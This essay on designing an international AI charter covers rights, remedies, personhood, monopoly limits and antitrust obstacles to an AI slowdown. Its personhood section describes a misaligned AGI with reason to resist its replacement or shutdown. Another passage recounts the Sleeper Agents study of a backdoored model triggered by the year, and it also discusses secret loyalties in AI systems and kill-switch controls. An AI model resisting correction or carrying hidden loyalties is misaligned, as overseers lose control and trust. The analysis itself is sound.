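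Francesca Fanucci, a lawyer at the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law quoted by SecurityWeek, said that the obligations are so broad and "fraught with caveats" that they may be hard to enforce. Her criticism of the national-security exemption seems right, since almost anything can count as national security when countries are on bad terms. But the exemption only releases states from the new convention, and older treaties on privacy and fair trials still bind the states that ratified them.

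According to the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024), the drafters added duties that make existing human rights easier to use and did not intend to create new ones. States must ensure that those who run AI systems that significantly affect human rights keep records, and that the people affected get enough information to contest a decision and can complain to a competent authority. Each state must also decide for itself whether to ban uses of AI that it finds incompatible with human rights.

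The convention is not yet in force. It needs five ratifications, including at least three by member states of the Council of Europe (Wahl, *Anniversary of CoE's AI Convention*). The Dutch Treaty Database lists 21 signatories, most recently Albania in June 2026, but only one ratification, by the EU in May 2026. The EU is not a member of the Council of Europe, so its ratification does not count towards the required three. The United States signed in September 2024, but China has not signed.

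### The Pro-Human AI Declaration

The Future of Life Institute's *Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) covers more rights than the convention, but it has no legal force, and signatories agree only with "the spirit" of its 33 principles. A coalition finalised the principles in New Orleans in January 2026 and launched them on 4 March. *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) lists supporters who rarely agree, including Steve Bannon, Susan Rice, Ralph Nader and Glenn Beck, along with trade unions and evangelical groups.

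Several of the declaration's principles would fit in a charter with little change. People should be able to see, correct and delete their personal data, including data in training sets and conclusions an AI has drawn about them. AI should identify itself as artificial, and companies should not exploit data about users' mental or emotional states. Executives should face criminal penalties for systems that cause catastrophic harm. The declaration also opposes AI monopolies. However, many of the principles don't specify who has the duty. For example, "AI must not curtail individual liberty" could be an instruction to a developer, a police force or a legislature.

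The Future of Life Institute's *New Poll* (2026) reports strong support for these ideas among 1,004 likely American voters, with a margin of error of 4.7 points. Offered two visions of AI, 80% chose the one with human control, privacy and accountability, and 10% chose fast progress with few rules. Trump voters preferred the first by 73% to 14%. These results are partly due to the question's wording, which put half a dozen attractive promises on one side. Questions about single principles are more informative. On those, 85% agreed that people should be able to understand and override AI, and 77% supported the criminal penalties. The published results contain no figure for the principle against AI personhood, and they cover only one of the countries whose consent a charter would need.

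### The rights a charter could list

Existing law protects life and security. The International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights forbids arbitrary killing, and the UN Human Rights Committee, the independent experts who monitor it, reads it as requiring states to act against foreseeable threats to life. But a complaint usually has to come from a victim. In 1996 the committee rejected a complaint by residents of French Polynesia against French nuclear tests because they had not shown that harm had happened or was imminent. A complaint about a dangerous training run in another country would probably fail for the same reason, and after a catastrophe there might be nobody left to complain. A charter could fill this gap by letting people challenge a training run on the ground that the developer had skipped a required safety check, without proving that they personally would be harmed.

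Privacy law has a different weakness. The covenant prohibits "arbitrary or unlawful" interference with privacy, but governments disagree about what is arbitrary. The European Court of Human Rights accepted in 2021 that states may intercept communications in bulk with proper safeguards. For most of history, the cost of labour also limited surveillance. East Germany's secret police had about 91,000 full-time staff for a population of 16 million and still could not read everything. AI could, so a rule about collecting data would no longer be enough. The charter would also have to restrict the analysis of data that a state or company already holds, for instance by requiring an independent judge to approve any search for suspects across a whole population.

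A dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon shows why such a rule should not be left to the companies. Anthropic wanted assurances that the US government would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The Next Web reported in October 2026 that the government refused any restrictions, the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, and a federal appeals court upheld the designation two to one. A court in California had found a parallel designation unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Whoever is right about the law, a citizen's privacy should not depend on whether a supplier can withstand government pressure. The surveillance assurance Anthropic asked for also would not have protected people outside the United States.

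The covenant provides a surprisingly strong basis for freedom from manipulation, because it protects the right to hold opinions "without interference" and allows no exceptions. But courts have rarely had to decide where persuasion becomes interference. Under the Council of Europe's convention, states should protect people's ability to form opinions freely and, where appropriate, seek to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a machine. Disclosure may not help much against a very persuasive system, since people can know that an adviser is artificial and still do whatever it recommends. A charter could prohibit particular methods, such as using a profile of someone's fears to tailor a message to them. Banning falsehood in general would be riskier, because a government could use the ban against its critics. People who are skilfully manipulated may never find out, so auditors would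 need access to records of what the system was trying to achieve.

The covenant guarantees a fair hearing in court, but many decisions that change people's lives never reach a court. EU data protection law goes further by giving people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to important decisions that a machine makes alone. The Council of Europe's explanatory report adds that a human reviewer should have the necessary competence, training and authority. The Council's safeguards for contesting a decision apply only where AI made it or "substantially informed" it, and each state defines that phrase.

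Superintelligence would make the competence requirement very hard to meet. A caseworker reviewing a machine that is better at the work in every respect will usually either agree with it or overrule it wrongly. In some cases a person might reasonably prefer the machine's decision. The power to reverse a decision seems worth protecting, along with reasons the affected person can understand and enough time to respond. For prison sentences, a charter might require a human judge even if that made decisions somewhat less accurate, because the convicted person could then hold somebody responsible.

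The right to political self-government includes voting and taking part in public affairs. The covenant guarantees both, though China has not ratified it. The covenant does not cover the more basic danger of AI replacing the soldiers, officials and taxpayers whom rulers have always needed, and who can refuse to cooperate. If AI could do all of their work, elections might continue while people lost the ability to resist a government that ignored the results. A charter could forbid governments to give command of the police and army to AI that obeys one person. The Forethought draft has a similar provision, under which constraints on its AI's values should prevent loyalty to "any single country or any single person".

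The last candidate is a right to enough to live on. A second UN covenant, on economic, social and cultural rights, recognises rights to work, social security and an adequate standard of living. But it requires states to fulfil these rights only progressively, up to the limit of their resources, and the United States has not ratified it. The covenant envisages international assistance but sets no amount. If machines took over most paid work and the profits went to companies in two or three countries, a poor state could comply fully with the covenant and still have almost nothing to distribute. An individual right to a minimum income would help only if the charter also said which states or companies must pay for it.

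### What the two main drafts offer individuals

Forethought's draft includes a commitment to respect every country's sovereignty when using AI, and not to use AI to persecute people "on its own soil". The draft offers this as a benefit to non-member countries in good standing, and members receive it too. The commitment is therefore owed to governments, and if a country loses its good standing, everyone who lives there loses the protection. It is also unclear whose soil is meant. If it is that of the country receiving the promise, people there are protected from persecution by outsiders. If it is that of the country making the promise, a member that persecuted exiles abroad might not be breaking it.

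A government's good standing depends on complying with the training limits and not attacking members, regardless of how it treats its own people. A dictatorship could comply with the training limits, buy access to the project's models and use them to find dissidents. The project's definition of beneficial AGI includes protecting individual rights, and the project could refuse to build models that help with such work. But if it does not refuse, the draft gives individuals no complaint procedure and no remedy.

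Whistleblowers receive the strongest individual protection in either draft. Under Article X of the MIRI draft, people can anonymously report hidden chips, secret training or other violations in good faith. States may not dismiss, prosecute or threaten them, or let others do so. The same protection covers family members and close associates who are at risk. Any contract that forbids such a report is void. States also offer whistleblowers asylum and safe transit. These protections are detailed because the treaty depends on informers. They cover only reports of violations of the agreement and of activities that pose a serious risk of human extinction, so an employee who revealed that inspectors were selling people's medical records might not qualify.

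### From a right to a remedy

To enforce a right, a person needs to know that someone may have violated it, have standing to complain, and find a body that can order a change. Under an optional protocol to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, individuals can complain about a state to the Human Rights Committee once they have tried that state's courts. More than 110 states accept this procedure, but the United States, China and Britain do not, and the committee's decisions are not formally binding. The European Court of Human Rights can issue binding judgments and award compensation, but only against the 46 members of the Council of Europe.

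Under the Council of Europe's AI convention, complaints go to authorities within each state. The only international body it creates is a conference of the parties, which discusses problems and receives reports from governments, the first due within two years of joining. The convention requires each state to appoint an independent body to oversee compliance. Its explanatory report says that public-interest groups might sometimes bring complaints on behalf of others, which would help victims who do not know that an AI was involved.

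Suppose a journalist in Ghana cannot board international flights and her bank closes her account, but nobody tells her why. A foreign intelligence service has used AI to search millions of messages, and the system has wrongly linked her to an armed group. The service has shared its list with airlines and banks.

She could sue the bank in Ghana, which might at least force it to name its source. Suing the foreign government there would be harder, because states are usually immune from one another's courts. Suing in a third country may not help. In 2017 an American appeals court dismissed a lawsuit by an American citizen in Maryland whose computer had been infected with spyware, allegedly by Ethiopia. The court held that the law lifts a foreign state's immunity only if the entire wrong took place in the United States.

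Her other options depend on whose system it was. If it was Britain's, she could try the British courts and then the European Court, which in 2023 allowed people living abroad to complain about British interception. If it was America's, she could not go to the Human Rights Committee, and the United States does not accept that the covenant protects people outside its territory. Once in force, the AI convention would let either government invoke national security. Under the Forethought draft, Ghana might complain on her behalf that the responsible member had broken its promise. But enforcement needs two-thirds of the votes, so the United States, with 52%, could block any action against itself.

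A charter could let her complain directly to an office in Ghana, which would pass the case to an international tribunal. Judges with security clearance would examine the system's records, and a cleared lawyer would argue for her without telling her the secrets. If she won, the tribunal could order the service to delete the link, notify every bank and airline that had received it, and pay for her losses. The tribunal would also need the power to suspend use of the list while it considered the case, since an AI can repeat the same mistake against thousands of people before a hearing ends.

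The United States set a partial precedent in 2022 when it created a court to review complaints that people in approved foreign jurisdictions make about American surveillance. National authorities in those jurisdictions forward the complaints. Complainants learn only that the court either found no violation or ordered a suitable remedy, and are not told which. This protects the secret but gives the journalist nothing to show her bank. A better rule would let the tribunal issue a certificate clearing her name without confirming how the mistake arose.

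### Protection from the charter's own inspectors

The objection that a treaty against superintelligence would enable repression is strongest against the MIRI draft's rules on researchers. Article IX requires each state to set up an agency that keeps in touch with scientists working near forbidden topics and penalises prohibited research. American and Chinese officials may interview researchers, monitor their employment and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. The draft also forbids teaching or publishing prohibited research. In a footnote, Scher and colleagues suggest that governments might consider treating deliberate attempts to build superintelligence as a crime against humanity.

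The number of people affected depends on how broadly the restrictions apply. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have around 5,000 research staff and that about 70,000 people attend top AI conferences. Hardware companies employ roughly another million people, and tens of millions may have basic technical knowledge of AI. Scher and colleagues think that only thousands or tens of thousands have the skills to contribute to the restricted research. An authoritarian government could still stretch "adjacent areas" to cover a scientist it already disliked, and say that the treaty required it to monitor her.

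Scher and colleagues mainly reply that uncontrolled development would concentrate power more dangerously. They add that governments already inspect nuclear sites, restrict some research and conduct extensive surveillance. Narrow powers, international control and transparency, they argue, could limit abuse. They also argue that restricting research now prevents worse surveillance later. If algorithms kept improving, ordinary computers would eventually be able to train dangerous models, and governments would have to monitor those computers too, which they consider morally undesirable.

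The comparison with uncontrolled development is a good one, but it does not settle whether the draft protects researchers well enough. A treaty could ban superintelligence and still give a scientist the right to see her file, contest it and have it deleted when the monitoring ends. Article IX calls for officials to keep sensitive information confidential, and Article VIII lets researchers ask where the boundary of permitted research lies, but neither gives a researcher a way to challenge the decision to monitor her. Article IX also allows her home state to oversee interviews "to ensure no misconduct", but she may have more to fear from that state than from the interviewer.

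To protect confidential information, Scher and colleagues suggest in the commentary borrowing from intelligence-sharing agreements, under which a recipient cannot pass information on without the originating agency's permission, possibly even to an oversight body. Applied to researchers, that rule could stop a tribunal from seeing the evidence against them, so a charter would need an exception for courts and complaint bodies.

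Tracking chips is less threatening because very few individuals own the hardware. Sixteen H100s, the draft's limit, were worth about $500,000 in 2025. The privacy risk comes from monitoring what the chips do. Scher and colleagues want inspectors to have only the information they need, without access to users' data. But one method in the draft is to rerun declared workloads and check that the results match, and rerunning a chatbot's workload requires the users' conversations. Inspectors could do this inside sealed equipment that reports only whether the results matched, and a charter could require that.

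### The dispute over AI personhood

Legal personhood is the capacity to hold rights and duties in law. Companies have it, and so does a river in New Zealand. The Pro-Human AI Declaration states that governments must not grant it to AI and that developers should not design systems "such that they deserve personhood". The second provision seems to allow that a machine could deserve it. According to Catholic World News, Pope Leo XIV told AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI rights or legal personhood risks obscuring human responsibility.

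The concern is practical as well as moral. If the law treated an AI agent as solely responsible for its actions, a company could have an agent with no money run a risky business, and victims who won lawsuits against the agent would collect nothing. The declaration therefore also says that AI must not act as a "liability shield" for those who deploy it.

Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, argue that AIs should have limited rights because this would make humans safer. Their argument does not assume that AIs are conscious. It starts with a misaligned AGI, meaning one that pursues goals its owner does not want. Their longer paper, *AI Rights for Human Safety*, describes an owner whose AGI has goals that overlap with the owner's by 40%. The owner would gladly replace it with a system whose goals overlap by 80%. The AGI expects this and has a reason to resist, since it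 cannot achieve its goals once it is switched off. The owner expects resistance and so has a reason to act sooner. Both would be better off at peace, but neither can trust the other to keep it.

This is a prisoner's dilemma: each side does best by attacking, whatever the other does, although both would prefer peace to mutual attack. Threatening the AGI with punishment adds little deterrence, because it already expects the worst. Salib and Goldstein also reject giving the AGI only a right not to be switched off. Humans could not credibly promise to honour that right as AI became more capable, and it would benefit one side only by harming the other.

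Contracts, they argue, can change the incentives. An AGI might trade a cancer treatment for computing time to use on its own goals, and both sides would gain. It would need property rights to keep what it earned, and the right to bring certain lawsuits so that nobody could simply extort it. It would not need a vote. With repeated trade, peace becomes worth more than a successful attack, because an attack ends the trade. Made-up payoffs show the change:

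| What the two sides do | Without trade | With trade |
|---|---|---|
| Both stay peaceful | 3 each | 8 each |
| Only one attacks | Attacker 4, victim 0 | Attacker 4, victim 0 |
| Both attack | 1 each | 1 each |

Without trade, attacking a peaceful opponent yields a payoff of 4, compared with 3 for staying peaceful, and attacking an aggressive one yields 1 rather than 0, so both sides attack. With trade, staying peaceful towards a peaceful opponent yields 8, compared with 4 for attacking. Attacking is still the better response if a side expects to be attacked. So in this example the rights make peace possible but don't guarantee it, and each side still needs a reason to trust the other.

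Salib and Goldstein add that an AI with property has something to lose, so courts could fine it for buying weapons or trying to improve its own mind, much as they fine companies. They accept that rights might help a misaligned AI gain power, but they expect trade to remain worthwhile for a long time because of comparative advantage. If an AI could spend an hour either on research worth $10,000 or on sorting 200 parcels, each parcel it sorted would cost it $50 of research. It would therefore gain by paying a slower human less than $50 per parcel.

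The argument is weaker if the AI in this example could cheaply run another copy of itself to sort the parcels. It would then give up very little research and would pay very little for human help. A person might have a comparative advantage and still earn too little to live on. A superintelligence that could easily take what it wanted would also have less to gain from bargaining than the moderately powerful AGI in the model. Salib and Goldstein themselves say that the incentives fail once humans have nothing meaningful left to trade.

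How much this matters to a charter depends on what the charter allows people to build. If the MIRI draft worked as intended, development would stop before the kind of AGI that Salib and Goldstein describe, and a clause against personhood would have few drawbacks. The Forethought project would build such systems, so its members would need to work out what a misaligned one could gain by cooperating. They could test the idea without granting full personhood by letting an AI hold a supervised fund and make small contracts while its developer and operator remained liable for any harm. That would answer the worry about empty accounts, but it would not satisfy people who object to AI rights in principle. The AI might not be persuaded either if humans could confiscate the fund at any time.

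## Limits on monopolies of power and knowledge

If one company or government ran the only superintelligence, courts, hospitals and armies might all come to depend on it. A judge would then hesitate to order it to stop, so a right to complain about its operator would be less useful. The Future of Life Institute's declaration opposes AI monopolies that "concentrate power, stifle innovation, and imperil entrepreneurship", but it doesn't define a monopoly or provide a mechanism for preventing one. A charter would need to do both, and the word "monopoly" covers several different problems.

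### Four kinds of monopoly

- Market dominance in AI services means that one company sells so much of the AI people use that it can raise prices or worsen its terms without losing many customers.
- Sole possession of the most capable system means that one company or state has an AI that nobody else can match, whether or not it sells access.
- Exclusive ownership of discoveries means that one owner controls what an AI has found, through patents or through secrecy.
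- Political control means that whoever holds one of these advantages uses it to rule people who can neither refuse nor remove them.

A company could dominate the market with a model barely better than its rivals'. A laboratory that kept its best model for its own researchers would have a unique model but no market share. A university could use an ordinary AI to find a cancer drug and then patent it. Any of these could lead to political control. A government with the only superintelligence might break its rivals' codes and plan better than their generals. A company that owned the only cheap source of energy could dictate a small country's tax law.

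### Where competition law stops

Competition law, which Americans call antitrust law, deals mainly with market dominance and tolerates much of it. Section 2 of the Sherman Act, the main American statute since 1890, forbids monopolising a market, which courts read as a ban on gaining or keeping monopoly power by unfairly excluding rivals. A company that wins the market with a better product breaks no law and may charge high prices. European law likewise forbids the abuse of a dominant position but not the position itself. This tolerance is sensible because companies would invest less if success were illegal. But a laboratory that built superintelligence first, through better research, would have won by merit on almost any reading, so competition authorities would have little ground to act.

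Antitrust cases would also be slow. The US Justice Department sued Google over internet search in October 2020, and the judge did not decide on remedies until September 2025. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) cites a finding by the testing organisation METR that the length of the software tasks AI can complete on its own doubles roughly every four months. If that continued, the length would double fourteen times during a case as long as Google's, increasing by a factor of about 16,000.

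Some rules apply before any abuse occurs. Authorities review large mergers in advance, and the European Union's Digital Markets Act imposes duties on the biggest platforms. But a platform normally falls under the act only if it has at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, which an unreleased model would not have.

Competition law is also national, or in Europe's case regional. An authority can fine a foreign company, but only for harm in its own market, and a company that dislikes a small country's orders can leave. The United States has allowed its exporters to form cartels for foreign sales since 1918, provided they do not harm competition at home. Competition laws regulate businesses and mostly do not apply to governments, so they would do little to restrain a state that built the only superintelligence.

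A patent gives an inventor a legal monopoly, usually for twenty years, in exchange for publishing the invention. Trade secret protection has no time limit and doesn't require publication. Courts in the United States and Britain have held that only a human can be an inventor, so a company whose AI made a discovery with no human inventor might be unable to patent it and would have a strong reason to keep it secret.

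### What a charter could require

A charter could address market dominance with duties like those states have long imposed on telephone companies. Any company above a set share of the market might have to offer everyone the same terms, let customers take their data to a competitor, and get approval before buying a rival. The main dispute would be over where to set that share.

Sole possession calls for stricter rules, such as separating a system's developer from its users. In 1906 the US Congress barred railways from carrying most goods they had produced themselves, because a railway that owned coal mines could favour its own coal. An equivalent rule for AI would let a company run the most capable system as a service, but not use it to trade shares, develop drugs or advise political campaigns. The rule would have to cover affiliates, or the company could do these things through a subsidiary.

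Full separation is hard to apply to AI research. Developers use their models to build the next ones, which could make a small lead permanent. Separation would require a developer to hand that work to somebody else, and it is hard to see who that would be. A waiting period, like the 14 days that Anthropic has promised, is easier to apply but leaves most of the advantage in place.

The standard remedy for monopolies on discoveries is compulsory licensing, in which a public authority lets others use an invention without the owner's consent and sets the payment. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property already allows this for patents. Under a charter, the owner of an AI-discovered battery material might have ninety days to agree on a royalty with anyone who wanted to make it, after which a tribunal would set the price. This is milder than putting the discovery in the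 public domain, because the owner would still earn something.

There is good evidence on how well compulsory licensing works. In 1956 AT&T, whose Bell System dominated American telephones, settled an antitrust case by agreeing to license all its existing patents free of charge. The economist Martin Watzinger and colleagues found in 2020 that this led to a lasting increase in innovation outside telecommunications, but they found no effect within telecommunications, where Bell could still shut competitors out. A company that licensed its discoveries while keeping the only superintelligence would be in a similar position, because it would also make the discoveries that followed.

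Secrets are harder to license than patents, because a patent describes the invention. In 2004 the European Commission ordered Microsoft to give rivals the technical information they needed to make their software work with Windows, and Microsoft did not fully comply until late 2007. A charter would need to require that licences include the know-how, and to give inspectors the power to check that it is shared. A licence also doesn't help a country that lacks the factories or computers to use it.

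Limiting political control requires different clauses. The most specific candidate is a ban on secret loyalties, which would forbid anyone to train an AI to serve one person or state while it appears to serve its users. Forethought would write a similar limit into its AI's values. Secret loyalties are most dangerous in systems that soldiers, police and officials use. They could also spread, since an AI with a secret loyalty might pass it on to any successor it helped build.

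A hidden loyalty in an AI system would be hard to detect. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic trained a model to write safe code when its instructions gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when they gave the year as 2024. Standard safety training did not reliably remove the behaviour. Unlike the researchers, an inspector would not know what to look for. A charter might do better to control training, by requiring complete records of the training data and supervision by auditors from several countries. If one auditor tried to hide a loyalty in the system, the others would then have a chance to notice.

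### Bostrom's open global investment model

A charter could also limit who owns the developer. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) proposes that one or more companies build AGI, regulated by their host government and with shares sold to people and governments worldwide. His fullest example is a single American company, which he calls AGI Corp. Foreign governments and their citizens, including those of rivals of the United States, could buy shares, perhaps up to 20% for any one country. The company would put data centres in several countries, and the American government would promise not to nationalise it or tax away its profits.

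Bostrom's main reason is that property rights are old and well tested, while a new institution for AGI would face its first serious test at the worst possible time. Powerful investors would defend the arrangement because they had money in it. A rival state that owned part of the company might also feel less need to race against it. He calls the model "very imperfect" and intends it for the period before full superintelligence.

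He also argues that it would be fairer than a national project, and backs this up with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. To calculate it, line people up from poorest to richest and plot the share of the total that each fraction of them owns. If B is the area under that curve, the coefficient is

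G = 1 − 2B.

If all Americans owned equal shares of a national AGI project and nobody else owned any, the global Gini coefficient of ownership would be about 0.96. Americans are 4.2% of the world's people, so the Lorenz curve would stay at zero for the first 95.8% and then climb in a straight line to 1. The triangle under it has area B = ½ × 0.042 × 1 = 0.021, which gives G = 1 − 2B ≈ 0.96. For global share ownership, Bostrom estimates 0.90 to 0.92. Taxes on the company's profits would spread the gains further.

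The comparison is an argument against nationalisation, but both figures represent extreme inequality. Bostrom also assumes, in effect, that people would own AGI Corp in the same proportions as they own shares in general. If its founders and early backers kept large stakes, ownership could be much more unequal. Bostrom accepts that people in poor countries would have very little influence and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. He suggests that charities and governments could buy shares for them. Some people object in principle to any plan that enriches founders who, as they see it, made a catastrophe more likely. Under the model, the host government could tax those gains heavily but not confiscate them.

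Control is a bigger problem than money, because Bostrom allows for several classes of shares. In his example, a class A share has one vote, a class B share ten and a class C share a thousand, and class C could go to founders and other "key parties". If the public held 90 million class A shares and the founders held 100,000 class C shares, the founders would own about 0.1% of the company but cast 100 million of the 190 million votes. Bostrom would prefer to spread votes widely too, but a charter that relied on his model would have to require it. A cap on votes would limit control more effectively than a cap on shares, provided it counted a government, its investment funds and its state companies as one owner.

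Wide ownership also doesn't guarantee access to the technology. Bostrom acknowledges that the United States might restrict exports of the best AI for security reasons, and that China might therefore continue its own project even if it held shares in the American one.

Governments could give AGI Corp a large lead by subsidising it, restricting its competitors' access to chips and waiving antitrust enforcement so that it could buy those competitors. AGI Corp would then be a monopoly with many owners. In the other version of the model, several companies compete, none has as much power as AGI Corp would, and customers get more of the gains through lower prices. But if one company refused to make a harmful product, another could sell it. Bostrom does not choose between the two versions.

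### Creating a monopoly on purpose

Forethought wants an international project to have a monopoly on AGI, at least in the short term, and ranks this feature just below political feasibility. Its argument has several steps, and a charter's drafters could accept some without accepting the others.

One claim is that competition makes developers take risks they would otherwise avoid, and there is some evidence for it. In 2023 the Future of Life Institute asked laboratories to pause their largest training runs for six months. Tens of thousands of people signed the request but, as Felstead points out, no laboratory paused, since none could be confident that the others would follow. Competition also benefits safety, because customers can leave a careless company and rivals have an interest in exposing its failures. Those benefits would matter less if the first serious failure were a catastrophe.

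The monopolist also needs a long lead. Forethought would seek one by pooling members' money and banning frontier training outside the project. If China stayed out, the lead would depend on how quickly Chinese developers could catch up, including by copying.

Forethought thinks a lead could let the project slow down at dangerous moments, speed up the more benign uses of AI, forbid the worst ones, and guard the model weights more easily. But nothing forces a monopolist to do any of this, and the project might instead waste the time it gained or use it to extend its power. Forethought counts incompetence that leads to an AI takeover among the risks of a more bureaucratic project.

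Checks inside the project would also stop any one member from taking over. Forethought argues that the member countries would insist on safeguards because each would fear losing power to the others. Leaders of all the founding members would have access to kill switches in the data centres. If technically feasible, the project would also encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and two-thirds of the founders would have to agree before anyone could decrypt them. These precautions are sensible, but a computer generally has to decrypt the weights to run the model. The encryption would therefore protect a stored copy much better than one running in a data centre in the United States, where half the project's computing power would be. Forethought also promotes the plan to the United States as a way to "entrench its dominance in AI", which may worry the other founders.

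The last step, that the monopoly would end, looks the weakest. The draft sets a deadline for permanent arrangements, but by then the members would own the most valuable asset in the world and would be negotiating over whether to share it. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a discouraging precedent. The five nuclear powers it recognised promised to negotiate towards disarmament, but all five still have their weapons more than half a century later.

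Even if the monopoly ended on time, the project would own the intellectual property in its work until members voted to pass it to a company, so the monopoly on AGI would also be a monopoly on discoveries. A charter could accept a temporary monopoly on training frontier models and still require compulsory licences for what those models discovered. A licence to make a new battery doesn't help anyone train a rival AI, though a licence to use a new chip design might.

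A ban avoids a monopoly on superintelligence, but it also favours whoever is ahead when it starts. Under MIRI's draft, a company whose model was already above the training limit would keep it, while a competitor founded a year later in Nairobi could never lawfully train a model to match it. But the ban would also stop the leader from pulling further ahead, and being limited to a weaker model is a much smaller loss than living under somebody else's superintelligence. A charter could reduce the unfairness by letting companies keep using models above the limit only if they sold access to everyone on the same terms.

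### The perpetual technological cage

A monopoly on superintelligence could be a disaster for the countries outside it even if it worked perfectly. Suppose the United States and China solved alignment and shared control of superintelligence. They would have strong reasons to stop other countries from building their own, as the nuclear powers did with the bomb. But countries barred from the bomb by the Non-Proliferation Treaty could still invent medicines, engines and computers. A monopoly on superintelligence would also limit their ability to invent. If nearly all new technology came from machines that only two states could own, every other country's progress would depend on what those two allowed, perhaps forever.

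The argument depends on the two powers being able to control their AI, since an uncontrolled superintelligence would endanger them too. It also depends on them cooperating against everyone else. If they competed, each might offer technology to win allies, as the United States and the Soviet Union did with nuclear reactors in the 1950s. Smaller countries would then have some bargaining power, at least for a while.

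Forethought's draft partly meets the objection. Non-members in good standing would receive a share of the profits and could buy access to some of the project's models and trade in new products made with AI. But only members could buy frontier chips, so a non-member could use what the project sold but would have little chance of ever building an alternative. If the project found that a non-member was no longer in good standing, that non-member would lose all AI-related trade.

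If Indonesia, a non-member, wanted to use the project's AI to design a vaccine for a disease common in its islands, the project might refuse because the same knowledge could help someone make a weapon. That could well be the right decision, but Indonesia would have no other superintelligence to consult and nobody independent to ask whether the reason was genuine, even if the project's own contractor offered to sell it the vaccine a year later.

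Defenders of a safety monopoly can reply that most countries could never afford a trillion-dollar training run, so they would lose only a freedom they could not use. Many already depend on a few foreign companies for advanced chips. This argument has some merit, but countries that depend on others today are still free to improve their position, as South Korea did when it built a chip industry in a few decades, and the restriction would remove that option.

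The safety argument justifies limits on who may train the most dangerous systems, but it gives much less support for letting the owners of those systems choose customers for political reasons. A charter could make research access a right, allow refusals only on published safety grounds, and let a refused country appeal to someone outside the project. It could also make the limits on training expire unless states outside the project agreed to renew them.

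### The lawsuit over slowing down

Existing competition law can hinder safety as well as fail to prevent monopoly. On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay urging AI companies to slow down together. On 18 September, four paying AI subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI in a federal court in California. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to improve their products more slowly than they would have if competing, making subscriptions worth less. They want triple damages and an order against the agreement, as Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*.

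The plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* rely, unusually, on public statements and press reports rather than leaked emails or secret witnesses. They describe an agreement "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public", and treat Amodei's essay as the offer. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown* (Huamani, 2026) reports their claim that Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Amodei had written that the government would need to issue a "narrow waiver" for certain safety conversations. Altman replied that OpenAI did not need to wait for one, and a day later its policy chief, Chris Lehane, confirmed that it had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs present this as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead.

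The plaintiffs rely on Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Publicly supporting the same idea may not amount to an agreement, and American law protects companies that jointly lobby the government. Lehane's confirmation could matter more than the essay, depending on what the companies were working on. If they were sharing test methods, that would be hard to call a slowdown. The plaintiffs accept that any company may slow down on its own, and that all of them may ask for regulation or an exemption.

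If there was an agreement, the companies might find it hard to defend. Courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, under the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds outright, including deals between competitors to limit output. Felstead, writing before the lawsuit, warned that a joint pause could look like such a deal. Safety concerns may not excuse it. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected engineers' argument that a ban on competitive bidding protected the public from dangerous work, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition. Felstead acknowledges that a court might be more lenient with AI, where the possible harm is catastrophic and falls largely on outsiders.

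He illustrates the problem with a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. When a model failed a test for dangerous abilities, its developer would stop work on it and notify the other developers, which would pause similar models. If each company decided for itself whether to pause, there would be little legal risk and probably little effect. A formal agreement would work better but carry much more legal risk. Each company could instead sign a separate contract with the same auditor, which is easier to defend, though one company's failed test would still hold back another's product. The features that would make a pause credible, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, would also help a plaintiff prove that an agreement existed.

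Companies that want an antitrust exemption so that they can cooperate have found little support in Washington. Senators tried to add an AI exemption to a defence bill, as Gold (2026) reported in *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill*, but Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission, which shares antitrust enforcement with the Justice Department, gave his personal opinion that everyone should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want an exemption along with new regulations. He said the regulations would protect established companies from new challengers (Godoy, 2026, *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). The administration later called the request "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, which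 described the proposed exemption as broad. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request "a ruse".

Amodei had answered a similar charge in August. Fortune (2026) quotes him as saying that whether regulation protects or constrains big companies "really depends on what the 'regulation' consists of", and that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down the leading developers. His general point seems right, but the companies asking for an exemption would benefit if it were badly designed, so they are poor judges of how narrow it is.

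The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked a group of antitrust specialists how the law should treat an agreement to slow the release of new capabilities. Most opposed a formal exemption but saw value in guidance from antitrust agencies. One suggested business review letters, in which the Justice Department tells companies in advance whether it would challenge a plan. The same specialist noted that industries have a long history of using safety as a cover for anticompetitive standards. Another doubted that competition agencies should weigh safety against competition, because they lack the expertise and might then have to consider many other social goals. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that companies already have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

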